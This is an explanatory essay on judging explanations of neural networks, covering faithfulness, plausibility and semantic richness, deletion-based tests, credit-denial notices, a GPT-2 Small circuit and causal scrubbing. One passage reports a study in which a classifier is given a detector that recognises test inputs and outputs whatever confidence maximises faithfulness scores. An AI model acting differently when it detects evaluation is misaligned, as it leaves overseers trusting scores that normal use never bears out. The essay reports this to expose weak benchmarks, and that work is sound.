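# Faithfulness and semantic richness as criteria for judging explanations of neural networks

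## What do faithfulness and richness mean for an explanation of a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers. An automatic training procedure sets those numbers rather than a programmer, so the people who build or rely on a network often cannot say how it arrives at its answers, and they look for explanations. An explanation, in the broad sense, is any statement, diagram or simpler model meant to account for what a network does or how it does it. It can be a photograph with the influential pixels highlighted, an English sentence, a few lines of pseudocode or a list of numbers.

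Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the network. Semantic richness, or richness for short, is how much meaningful structure the explanation conveys, such as parts, links between parts, concepts or an algorithm. An explanation can do well on one criterion and badly on the other. For example, a printout of every number in the network is completely accurate but conveys almost no meaningful structure, while a clear and satisfying story about the network can be false.

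### Inside a network

A neural network consists of nodes in layers. Each node receives numbers, forms a weighted sum of them, applies a simple non-linear function and sends the result on (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020, *What is Interpretability?*). The first layer takes the input, such as the pixel values of an image, and the last returns the output, often a probability for each possible class. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, but the network's internal activity, meaning the numbers its nodes produce, changes with the input.

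One node is enough for an example. Give it two inputs, x1 and x2, weights of 1 on both, a constant of −1, and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

output = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the output is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Training finds such weights by reducing the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts. Researchers find out what a part contributes by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the network, or of its input, and seeing what changes. Overwriting x2 with 0 in the small network makes the output 0 for either value of x1. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers credit with performing a particular task.

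Two further tools are themselves trained models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity at one place in a network as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that a person can name each feature. A transcoder imitates the computation of a whole layer, predicting the layer's output from its input using a few active features.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince people without being true of the network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process. They report that other authors have used "fidelity", "accountability", "descriptive accuracy" and several other terms to mean roughly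 faithfulness, and "persuasiveness" to mean plausibility.

Their first example is a model with an extra component, trained on human-written reasons, that writes out a reason for each decision. This training rewards sentences that resemble human reasons, whether or not they reflect the computation behind the decision. Camburu (2020) studied models of this kind in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. She collected about 570,000 human-written explanations of whether one sentence follows from another, trained networks to produce their own explanations, and then searched for inputs that would make a network contradict itself. A leading model of the time produced a significant number of contradictions, such as "there is a dog in the image" and "there is no dog ..." about the same picture. Camburu points out that a contradiction could mean either that the explanations misdescribe how the model decides,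 or that they describe it well and the model decides badly.

The danger of an unfaithful explanation is clearest when somebody acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing account of the reasons. If the judge mistakes this account for the model's actual reasoning, the judge may well be worse off than with no explanation.

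Checking whether explanations help people do their work doesn't establish that they are faithful, because an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the silly ones and make better decisions, although the highlighted items had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

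They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether the explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This is a little too strong as a general rule, since anyone can check a claim about the one-node network above by doing the arithmetic. But the argument holds for networks too large to follow by hand, where a reader's approval measures only plausibility.

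The same goes for comparing an explanation with a "correct" one that people prepared in advance. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, recall a well-known image classifier that recognised huskies by the snow around them. Human annotators asked to mark the relevant part of the picture would mark the dog, so an explanation that highlighted the snow would score badly even though it correctly identified what the classifier used.

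An explanation can be true of a network in two ways. Behavioural faithfulness means that the outputs it predicts match the network's outputs, and mechanistic faithfulness means that the steps it describes match the steps the network carries out. Both can be a matter of degree, and Jacovi and Goldberg call for a graded notion of faithfulness.

### Richness and coverage

"Semantic richness" is a working term here, as research on neural networks has no agreed definition or measure of it. The term is established in the psychology of reading, where *ERP measures of semantic richness* (2013) defines it as the amount of meaning-related information that a word possesses. The paper lists several measures, including the number of features people name for a word (a knife is sharp, is a utensil, is found in kitchens), the number of other words it brings to mind, and the number of its related senses ("table"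 has many, "guitar" has one). In *Introduction to the research topic meaning in mind*, Pexman, Siakaluk and Yap (2013) report that readers recognise richer words faster and more accurately, and warn that semantic richness "is not a unitary concept". These measures do not carry over to explanations of networks, but the warning probably does, since an explanation might name many concepts without linking them, or lay out an algorithm whose variables have no names.

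Writers on neural networks use related notions instead of semantic richness. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, use interpretability, which requires descriptions simple enough for a person to understand, in a vocabulary meaningful to that person. Researchers who explain image classifiers through concepts, such as stripes or wheels, require meaningfulness. According to *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), a single pixel may well not be meaningful, but a patch of the image that contains a texture or part of an object is, provided that different people attach similar meanings to it. Researchers still pair the two criteria. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that shows where in an image each concept appears and how it contributes to the prediction. Its stated aim is to provide both faithfulness and interpretability.

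Interpretability and plausibility overlap with richness but differ from it. Interpretability, as Gilpin and colleagues define it, depends on the reader's knowledge and is greater for simpler explanations, but a very simple explanation may convey little structure. Plausibility differs even more from richness because it concerns whether the reader believes the explanation. A detailed algorithm can be rich even if everyone finds it unlikely.

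Coverage is a separate property, which measures how much of the network's behaviour, or of its parts, an explanation accounts for. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes an earlier experiment with a recommendation system, in which Kulesza and colleagues varied the soundness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth") of explanations. They found that completeness mattered for whether participants formed an accurate picture of the system. Soundness corresponds to faithfulness and completeness to coverage. Gilpin and colleagues use "completeness" differently, to include both accuracy and the range of situations in which an explanation lets someone anticipate the network's behaviour.

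### Evidence and the meaning people give it

People confuse true explanations with convincing ones partly because they treat an explanation as a single thing. Rizzo and colleagues propose splitting it into evidence and interpretation. The evidence is objective information extracted from the model, such as its weights, its gradients (which measure how strongly the output reacts to small changes), or its attention weights (which set how much each word contributes at a given step). The interpretation is a function that assigns meaning to the evidence, and applying it to the evidence yields the explanation.

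Suppose a model classifies a film review as positive, with an attention weight of 0.8 on the word "excellent". The weight is a fact about the model, but the claim that the model classified the review as positive because of that word is a hypothesis about what the weight does, and it may be wrong. On this account, evidence such as the weight has no meaning of its own, so faithfulness is a question about the interpretation. Rizzo and colleagues add that interpretations go wrong because people habitually explain behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. Reading these into a network's numbers produces accounts that sound right but may have little to do with the computation.

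They also sketch how a score could combine the two components. For each step i of the computation, let εᵢ be how much the evidence bears on that step and φᵢ be how accurately the interpretation describes it. The faithfulness of the whole explanation could then be Φ = Σ εᵢφᵢ, summed over the steps that involve the evidence. They offer this only as an example. The score mixes faithfulness with coverage, since a loose account of many steps can have the same total as an exact account of a few.

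### The straightforward explanation

For any network, the full trace of the computation that leads from a given input to its output is a completely accurate explanation of that output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this trace the straightforward explanation and observe that it is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. For the one-node network and the input (1, 1), the trace is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 − 1 = 1, then max(0, 1) = 1.

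A complete trace of a network's computation is too long to be useful as an explanation. According to Gilpin and colleagues, ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 5 × 10⁷ learned parameters and performs about 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations on a single image. A person reading the trace at one operation per second would need more than three hundred years to finish one image.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, assess the straightforward explanation against a list of virtues from the philosophy of science. They find it accurate, precise, consistent and falsifiable, but it fails on simplicity because it compresses nothing, and on unification because it treats every input separately and so cannot show what two inputs have in common. They also fault it for offering no new predictions, which is clearly right for the trace of a single run. A printout of all the weights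 does somewhat better because it determines the output for any input, but finding that output requires running the whole network again.

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a printout of a network's weights counts as an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues, discussing a network that grades breast tissue density in mammograms, hold that a list of every weight, together with the architecture and input values, explains a classification in the same sense that laws and initial conditions explain a physical event. They argue that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but no less an explanation, and that interpretation means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Under Rizzo and colleagues' split, the list is only evidence, and there is no explanation until someone says what the weights mean. The dispute is largely about the word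 "explanation", since both sides agree that the list is accurate and that a reader gets little from it. Erasmus and colleagues' usage is more convenient for comparing explanations because it allows the printout to be included as a case of complete faithfulness and almost no richness.

### Five explanations of one small network

The one-node network, with inputs of 0 and 1, is small enough to check every claim about it.

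| Explanation | Correct outputs on the four inputs | Faithfulness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The weights are 1 and 1, the constant is −1, and negative sums become 0" | 4 of 4 | Complete, for all inputs | Very low |
| "Both inputs matter" | Predicts none | True, but claims little | Low: names what is relevant |
| "It computes AND" | 4 of 4 | True for inputs of 0 and 1 | High: names a logical function |
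| "It reports x1" | 3 of 4 | False | Fairly high: states a full rule |
| "It multiplies the inputs" | 4 of 4 | True of the outputs at 0 and 1, false in between | High: names an arithmetic operation |

The printed weights seem like a better explanation here than they would in practice, because there are only three numbers. A reader can work out in a few seconds that the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. But the reader has to work that out alone, and could not do so with fifty million numbers.

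Suppose a network outputs 1 only when both of its inputs, x1 and x2, are 1. The explanation "both inputs matter" is true but not very informative, because it holds for ten of the sixteen possible rules that turn two inputs of 0 or 1 into an output of 0 or 1. Faithfulness rules out false explanations, but it doesn't always leave just one. When both inputs are 0, "the output is 0 because x1 is 0" and "the output is 0 because x2 is 0" are both correct, since either zero would have been enough. Camburu found more generally that even for trivial models, a prediction often has more than one correct explanation in terms of input features.

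The explanation "It computes AND" is true for inputs of 0 and 1. It gives all four outputs and describes the network with a concept the reader already has. It doesn't cover how the network computes those outputs, or what it does with other inputs, for which AND has no meaning.

The explanation "it reports x1" is as clear as the AND explanation and is wrong only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. Someone who had seen only the other three cases would find it convincing. But the claim "it always outputs 0" is also right in three of the four cases, even though it ignores the input. An agreement score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of an empty explanation.

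The multiplication explanation is harder to fault. It matches the network on all four inputs, and anyone who tested only those would have to call it behaviourally faithful. But when both inputs are 0.5, it predicts 0.25, while the network gives max(0, 0.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 0. The network adds the inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0, without ever multiplying the inputs together. For inputs between 0 and 1, the gap between the two formulas is the smaller of x1·x2 and (1 − x1)(1 − x2). The gap is largest, at 0.25, when both inputs are 0.5, and it is zero whenever either input is 0 or 1. A tester could therefore hold one input at 0 or 1, vary the other from 0 to 1, and never find the error.

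## How is faithfulness tested by changing the input?

Many explanations of a network's output list the parts of the input that mattered, such as words in a review, pixels in a photograph or entries on a loan application. A rationale is a set of such parts. A feature attribution gives every part a score, and taking the highest-scoring parts turns it into a rationale. Researchers test both kinds of explanation by changing the input and observing the output. If the marked parts mattered, deleting them should change the output. These tests need only the network's outputs, so they measure behavioural faithfulness.

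### Three formulas

Write s(x) for the probability that a network gives to the class it predicted for the input x, and R for the marked words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, defined two scores:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

The class stays fixed, even if the network would predict a different class for the shortened input. An explanation gets a good (low) sufficiency score when the chosen words support the prediction by themselves, and a good (high) comprehensiveness score when the prediction depends on those words. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the network became more confident in the class after the chosen words were removed. For feature attributions, DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words.

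Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a score that uses the attribution's numbers as well as their order. Let φ be the list of scores and I a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution that the tester chooses:

infidelity = average over I of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

The term φ·I multiplies each feature's score by the amount the feature changed and adds up the results. This sum is the predicted fall in the output. The rest of the bracket is the actual fall, so infidelity is the average squared error of the prediction. Lower infidelity is better because it means the scores more accurately predict the size of the output's changes.

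### One input, opposite rankings

Suppose a network reads three words and predicts a class with probability 0.90. With word 1 alone the probability is 0.60, and with word 2 or word 3 alone it is 0.50. With words 1 and 2 it is 0.80, with words 1 and 3 it is 0.65, and with words 2 and 3 it is 0.85. Three explanations each mark a single word:

| Marked word | Probability with that word alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without that word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
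|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Word 1 ranks first on sufficiency but last on comprehensiveness, where word 2 ranks first. Both rankings are correct. Word 1 raises the probability more by itself than either of the other words does, but removing it hardly lowers the probability, because words 2 and 3 together still bring it to 0.85.

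The scores with the lowest infidelity can rank either word 1 or word 2 first, depending on which changes the tester chooses. If the tester deletes one word at a time, the scores 0.05, 0.25 and 0.10 predict every fall in probability exactly, and word 2 ranks first. If the tester deletes two words at a time, the exact scores are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.15, and word 1 ranks first. For example, deleting words 2 and 3 lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, a fall of 0.30, which equals 0.15 + 0.15.

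Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known explanation methods are each optimal for some choice of changes. The gradient is optimal for very small changes to one feature at a time. Occlusion, which scores each feature by the effect of blanking it out, is optimal when one feature at a time is set to zero. Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which features could be added, are optimal for a particular weighting over sets of features. A method can therefore rank first because the tester happened to choose changes that suit it. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) raise a similar worry about deletion tests in general in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of more than 110 explanation methods. They point out that measuring the effect of deleting words is itself a way of explaining a prediction, so using it as a test assumes that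 its results are correct.

The tests disagree about the three words because the words interact. If each word added a fixed amount to the probability regardless of the other words, all these tests would put the same word first. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case. Its classifier answers yes if a graph, meaning a set of points that may be joined by lines, contains at least one line. If a graph has several lines and an explanation marks one of them, that line is enough for a yes, so the explanation is fully sufficient. Deleting the marked line doesn't change the answer, because the other lines remain, so the explanation's necessity score is zero. Only an explanation that marks every line gets a necessity score above zero.

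*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) presents a model with four inputs and three explanations of one output. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different explanation first, and the explanation with a perfect infidelity score comes last on the other two tests. The model isn't erratic, since adding an input never lowers its output.

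It is less clear how often this happens in practice. DeYoung and colleagues compared explanations from attention weights with those from gradients. On five of the seven datasets, gradients did better on comprehensiveness and attention did better on sufficiency. But the gaps in sufficiency were only 0.009 to 0.015, and on one of those five datasets a random ordering of the words scored better on sufficiency than either method. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, beat both methods on both tests on most of the datasets.

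### The choices inside a test

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in one form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

faithfulness of e = 𝒜[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation. The distribution ν determines the comparisons, meaning which altered inputs the tester sets beside the original. The assessment rule ℓ determines which response to each comparison counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation 𝒜 turns the assessments into one number. Six of the eight tests look like this:

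| Test | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Marked words deleted | The probability falls | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only marked words kept | The probability stays high | Mean |
| Insertion | A blurred image with the top-ranked pixels restored in steps | The probability is high | Mean |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Low-ranked features disturbed at random | The output hardly moves | Mean |
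| Infidelity | Changes from a chosen distribution | The forecast fall is close to the actual fall | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced by baseline values | Larger forecast falls go with larger actual falls | Correlation |

The result depends on how the comparisons are aggregated. Doubling every score in an attribution leaves its faithfulness correlation unchanged but can make its infidelity much worse, because every predicted change in output is twice as large.

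Shanklin and colleagues argue that tests of faithfulness can disagree because faithfulness is an incompletely specified relation between an explanation and a model. Two other possible reasons are that people mean different things by the word and that the tests are imperfect measurements of a single quantity. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. A list of words can be read as different claims. One reader may take "word 1" to mean that word 1 is enough to support the prediction, and another may take it to mean that the prediction depends on word 1. The general requirement of faithfulness doesn't specify what the claim is, which alternative inputs it covers or how strictly it must hold. On this view, no test is correct for every purpose, and a tester has to justify these choices by how people will use the explanation.

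Shanklin and colleagues argue convincingly that measurement error doesn't explain why the tests disagree, since the tests still disagree in the three-word example, where the numbers are exact. Their case against rival meanings of faithfulness as the explanation is weaker. Their scheme only admits tests that examine the model through its outputs on the original and altered inputs, so the tests share a standard of evidence partly because the scheme excludes tests that use a different one. They do mention the rival view that a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation.

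### Notices of credit denial

Shanklin and colleagues then apply their account to a legal requirement. When a US lender turns down a credit application, it must send the applicant a notice stating the "principal reasons". Official guidance requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored, but doesn't prescribe a method for selecting them. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that groups related entries into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model approves. It switches the factors from the reference values to the applicant's values in every order, and averages the change in score that each factor brings. These averages are Shapley values, and the notice names the factors with the largest ones.

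Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, this procedure ranks notices in the same order as a variant of faithfulness correlation. This test replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values, then correlates the fall in score with the share of the notice's factors that each group contains. Writing the procedure as a test makes two of its choices easy to examine.

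One choice is the reference profile, and the lending context offers guidance on it. A notice explains why the lender denied an application rather than approving it, and is meant to show applicants where they fell short. One example method in the official guidance compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. These points all favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but the researchers' own illustration used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each variable.

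The other choice, how to treat factors that interact, remains unresolved. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, late payments add 3 to an applicant's risk score and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. A short credit history and high use of available credit add 4, but only when they occur together. The Shapley calculation gives each of these two factors 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

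Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank the notices differently for this applicant too. Replacing late payments and inquiries with reference values lowers the score by 5.5, while replacing the short history and late payments lowers it by 7, so a notice that names the short history scores better on comprehensiveness. If only the named factors keep the applicant's values, late payments and inquiries preserve 5.5 points of risk, while the short history and late payments preserve only 3. The notice that the Shapley procedure selects, which names late payments and inquiries, therefore scores better on sufficiency.

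Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would not solve the problem. Suppose the model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither factor. Shanklin and colleagues offer no replacement rule and leave justifying the assessment rule and the aggregation to future work. Their account narrows the choice of reference but helps much less with the interactions that made the tests disagree.

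### Unnatural inputs

Deleting most of the words from a film review may lower a network's confidence because the result is unlike anything in its training data, rather than because the deleted words were important. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hooker and colleagues took the pixels that an explanation method ranked highest, deleted them from both the training and test images, and then trained new classifiers. These still achieved decent accuracy with 90 per cent of the pixels gone. Much of the fall that researchers see without retraining may therefore come from the unfamiliar inputs. But retraining produces a different network, so the test is no longer about the one that needed explaining.

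Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* how far a developer can exploit this weakness. They gave a film-review classifier a detector that recognises whether an input is a normal review, only the highlighted words, or a review with the highlighted words removed. On normal reviews, the classifier's accuracy and explanations stay the same. On the cut-down inputs, the system outputs whatever confidence gives the best score. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention-based explanations, and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly chosen highlights, which is higher than any real method scored without the detector. The scores therefore depend on behaviour that normal use never reveals, which matters if developers start to compete on them. Ordinary networks contain no such detector, so the result doesn't show that their scores are wrong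 by this much.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think that the usual form of the objection is too weak, because for any particular trained network, replacing part of the input clearly did cause the drop in confidence. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from its data, but on inputs unlike the training data, the output depends heavily on the random numbers training started from and on the designer's settings. They imagine a network that learned to classify the sentiment of single words. To test a word's importance, the tester replaces it with a blank symbol, so every importance score depends on the network's response to a symbol that never appeared in training.

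Their remedy is to add a second copy of each training example, with the same label but with randomly selected words removed, so that the network also trains on inputs with missing words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. The test can then be run on the same network that makes the predictions, but developers have to plan for this before training, so the method does not help an auditor who receives a finished network.

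Another remedy is to replace the deleted parts with realistic content. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, calls this the principled fix, but notes that it requires a second model to generate the content, and that somebody must then check that model's validity. Realistic replacements can also give credit to a feature that the network never uses. For example, if a network uses only income, but income is correlated with postcode, then knowing the postcode changes which incomes are realistic and therefore changes the expected output. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice posed in its title depends on the application, and reports that different choices worked better for credit risk and for biological discovery.

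*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) accepts unusual inputs as long as they suit the explanatory task. The paper examined methods that explain a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on altered inputs, some of which had impossible values, such as negative numbers for quantities that cannot be negative. It points out that neither rare nor impossible inputs prove an explanation inaccurate, since a tester may want to explore hypothetical cases. This seems right, and it fits the view that faithfulness is incompletely specified. Deleting a word is an exact test of whether the network's output would change without that word, but a much poorer test of what the network relies on when it reads ordinary reviews. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes later versions of the tests that disturb words less severely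 or rescale the scores to make them comparable between models, and still recommends treating the tests as specific diagnostics.

### What a list of inputs leaves out

Even a perfect test of this kind can only score a list of inputs. In the three-word example, no ranking of the words can show that words 2 and 3 reach 0.85 together but only 0.50 each on their own.

The tests also don't show how a network gets from its input to its output. When both inputs are 0 or 1, the one-node network from the previous section gives the same output as a network that multiplies its inputs. If deleting an input means setting it to 0, every deletion test on the input (1, 1) gives the two networks identical scores. Testing other inputs would distinguish these two networks, but some systems give matching outputs on every input. Lyu and colleagues mention sorting algorithms, which use different steps to turn a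 given list into the same sorted list.

The same gap appears in real image classifiers. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, searched directly for attributions with the highest insertion scores, then disabled the internal channels that had supported each network's original prediction. About 79 to 82 per cent of the insertion score remained, so the highlighted pixels were producing the right output largely through other channels.

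## Can an explanation match the outputs and still get the mechanism wrong?

Yes, because two procedures can return the same answers by different steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore define mechanistic faithfulness, which they call explanatory faithfulness, by what happens inside the network. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the activity it gives for every layer matches the network's actual activity at that layer, for inputs from some chosen distribution.

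The definition leaves two decisions to the tester. The first is how to translate between the explanation, which is usually in words or pseudocode, and the network's activity, which consists of numbers. The second is how finely to divide the computation into steps. For the one-node network, the explanation "It computes AND" has no intermediate steps, so only the outputs it predicts can be right or wrong.

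### A circuit in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small is a language model with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads, which move information between word positions. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary".

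"Interpretability in the Wild" identifies 26 attention heads that appear to carry out a simple algorithm: find the names in a sentence, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Some heads detect the repeated name. Others make later heads, called "name movers", attend less to it, and the name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

A language model gives every possible next word a raw score. Wang and colleagues subtracted John's score from Mary's and averaged the result over many sentences. Call this average F. For the whole network, F was 3.56. To run the circuit C without the rest of the network M, they overwrote the other heads with their average activity on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but erases the information about which name is repeated. They then judged the circuit by three criteria, where K is a set of heads that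 the tester removes:

- faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small
- completeness: |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every K inside the circuit
- minimality: for every head in the circuit, there is some K after whose removal the head makes a large difference to F(C)

Their "faithfulness" is behavioural, since it compares outputs. The circuit's F fell short of the network's by 0.46, or 13 per cent.

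Completeness is meant to detect when an explanation omits duplicate mechanisms. Suppose a network contains two identical circuits and outputs yes if either one does. Each circuit reproduces the network's outputs by itself, so each is faithful in this sense, but an explanation that includes only one misses half the mechanism. Removing that circuit from both the explanation and the network reveals the omission, because the explanation has no circuit left while the network still works. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers from GPT-2 Small, F fell by only 5 per cent because backup heads took over.

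They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and some other heads that push against the right answer. Its F was within 0.1 of the network's, closer than the full circuit's. Anyone choosing by faithfulness alone would have picked the circuit with known omissions. Removing random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, while the full circuit passed those tests. But a search for the most damaging sets of heads showed that the full circuit was incomplete too, with gaps between it and the network of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the network's original score.

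A prediction about new sentences provides better evidence for the algorithm. If the network finds the answer by dropping the repeated name, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the network ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of John did not have this effect. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

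### Swapping activity that should be equivalent

Removing heads tests whether they matter, but not whether they compute what the explanation attributes to them. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, also from 2022, describes a way to test what they compute. The researcher writes the explanation as a graph of small computations and matches each one to a part of the network. If the explanation is right, swapping the activity of those parts between certain inputs should not harm the network's performance.

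For example, suppose a network reads three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D outputs yes if either check succeeds. Part C and the third number are irrelevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number greater than 3, so the explanation permits replacing A's activity on one with its activity on the other. C's activity can come from any input. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output, makes all the permitted swaps at once with randomly chosen inputs, and measures the loss. A score of 100 per cent means the loss has not changed, and 0 per cent means it is as bad as with shuffled labels.

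Redwood Research tried this on a small network that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Their account made three claims. Testing the first two together recovered 88 per cent of the network's performance, testing the first and third recovered 84 per cent, and testing all three recovered 72 per cent. More specific claims permit more swaps, so they can fail in more ways.

A second test examined a simple account of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. If B followed A earlier in the text, the model predicts B after the next A. The account recovered only 35 per cent of the performance in a two-layer model. After the researchers expanded it to include more routes for the information, it recovered 86 per cent.

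A good score doesn't prove that an explanation is right. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a part of the network detects. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) looked for further failures using small computations whose steps were known. The test worked well on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, where explanations with more wrong steps had worse loss. But the explanation "it checks whether x₀ > x₁" got a perfect score on a program that actually checked whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁. The two checks always agree for positive numbers, and the explanation treated the whole calculation as one step, so the test had no intermediate values to swap.

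Scheurer and colleagues compare this problem to quicksort and mergesort, two algorithms that produce the same sorted list by different steps. One of the developers of causal scrubbing replied in the comments that it can tell the two apart if the explanation spells out the separate steps of quicksort. That seems right. Causal scrubbing tests the mechanism, but only in as much detail as the explanation provides.

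The test can also pass an explanation that gets the outputs wrong, because it averages the loss. For example, a program might read two coin flips and report the first, when the correct label is a third, unrelated flip. The program is right half the time. If the explanation is that the program reports the second flip, the test permits any swap of the first, and the program is still right half the time after those swaps. The swaps lower the loss on some inputs and raise it on others, and these changes cancel out. One suggestion in the discussion under the post is to choose the most damaging set of permitted swaps instead of averaging over random ones.

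Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful, human-understandable explanation of a network beyond toy models, and says the results helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. Another commenter replied that explanations of small arithmetic networks had held up well when tested with the method. The percentages are hard to interpret, and one of the researchers admitted a few months after publication that they were confused about what the numbers mean.

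### Agreement at every step

Causal scrubbing judges an explanation by the network's final performance. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that this never directly checks whether the intermediate steps correspond. Their alternative, which appeared at a machine learning conference in 2025, divides both the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. One function, α, translates the network's activity into the explanation's concepts, and another, γ, translates the concepts back into activity. The explanation then has to meet four conditions, or axioms:

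| | For each step by itself | For all the steps up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| The internal states match | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Putting the explanation's steps into the network leaves the output unchanged | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for a random input. In symbols, write t₁…tᵢ for the network's first i steps and h₁…hᵢ for the explanation's. Prefix equivalence then means that

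α(t₁…tᵢ(x)) = h₁…hᵢ(α(x)) with probability at least 1 − ε

The right-hand column of the table is necessary because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2 per cent of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on as many as 20 per cent.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the conditions to a small network they had trained on a logic problem. The network takes a formula such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)" and determines whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. On formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, it was right 99.76 per cent of the time. According to their explanation, the first block sorts the symbols into clauses, 34 neurons in the second block check the formula against different assignments, and the network outputs yes if any of these neurons is active.

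They compared two accounts of the 34 neurons. In the simpler account, each neuron has a list of assignments and becomes active if any of them makes the formula true. The other account uses decision trees, in which an assignment can also make a neuron less active.

| Account of the neurons | Internal state wrong | Final output changed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

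These figures are upper limits at 95 per cent confidence. The simple lists preserve the network's outputs better but describe its internal state less accurately, so a tester who looked only at outputs would choose the worse account of the mechanism. The first figure for each account makes it look worse than it is, because a state counts as wrong if even one of the 34 neurons is wrong.

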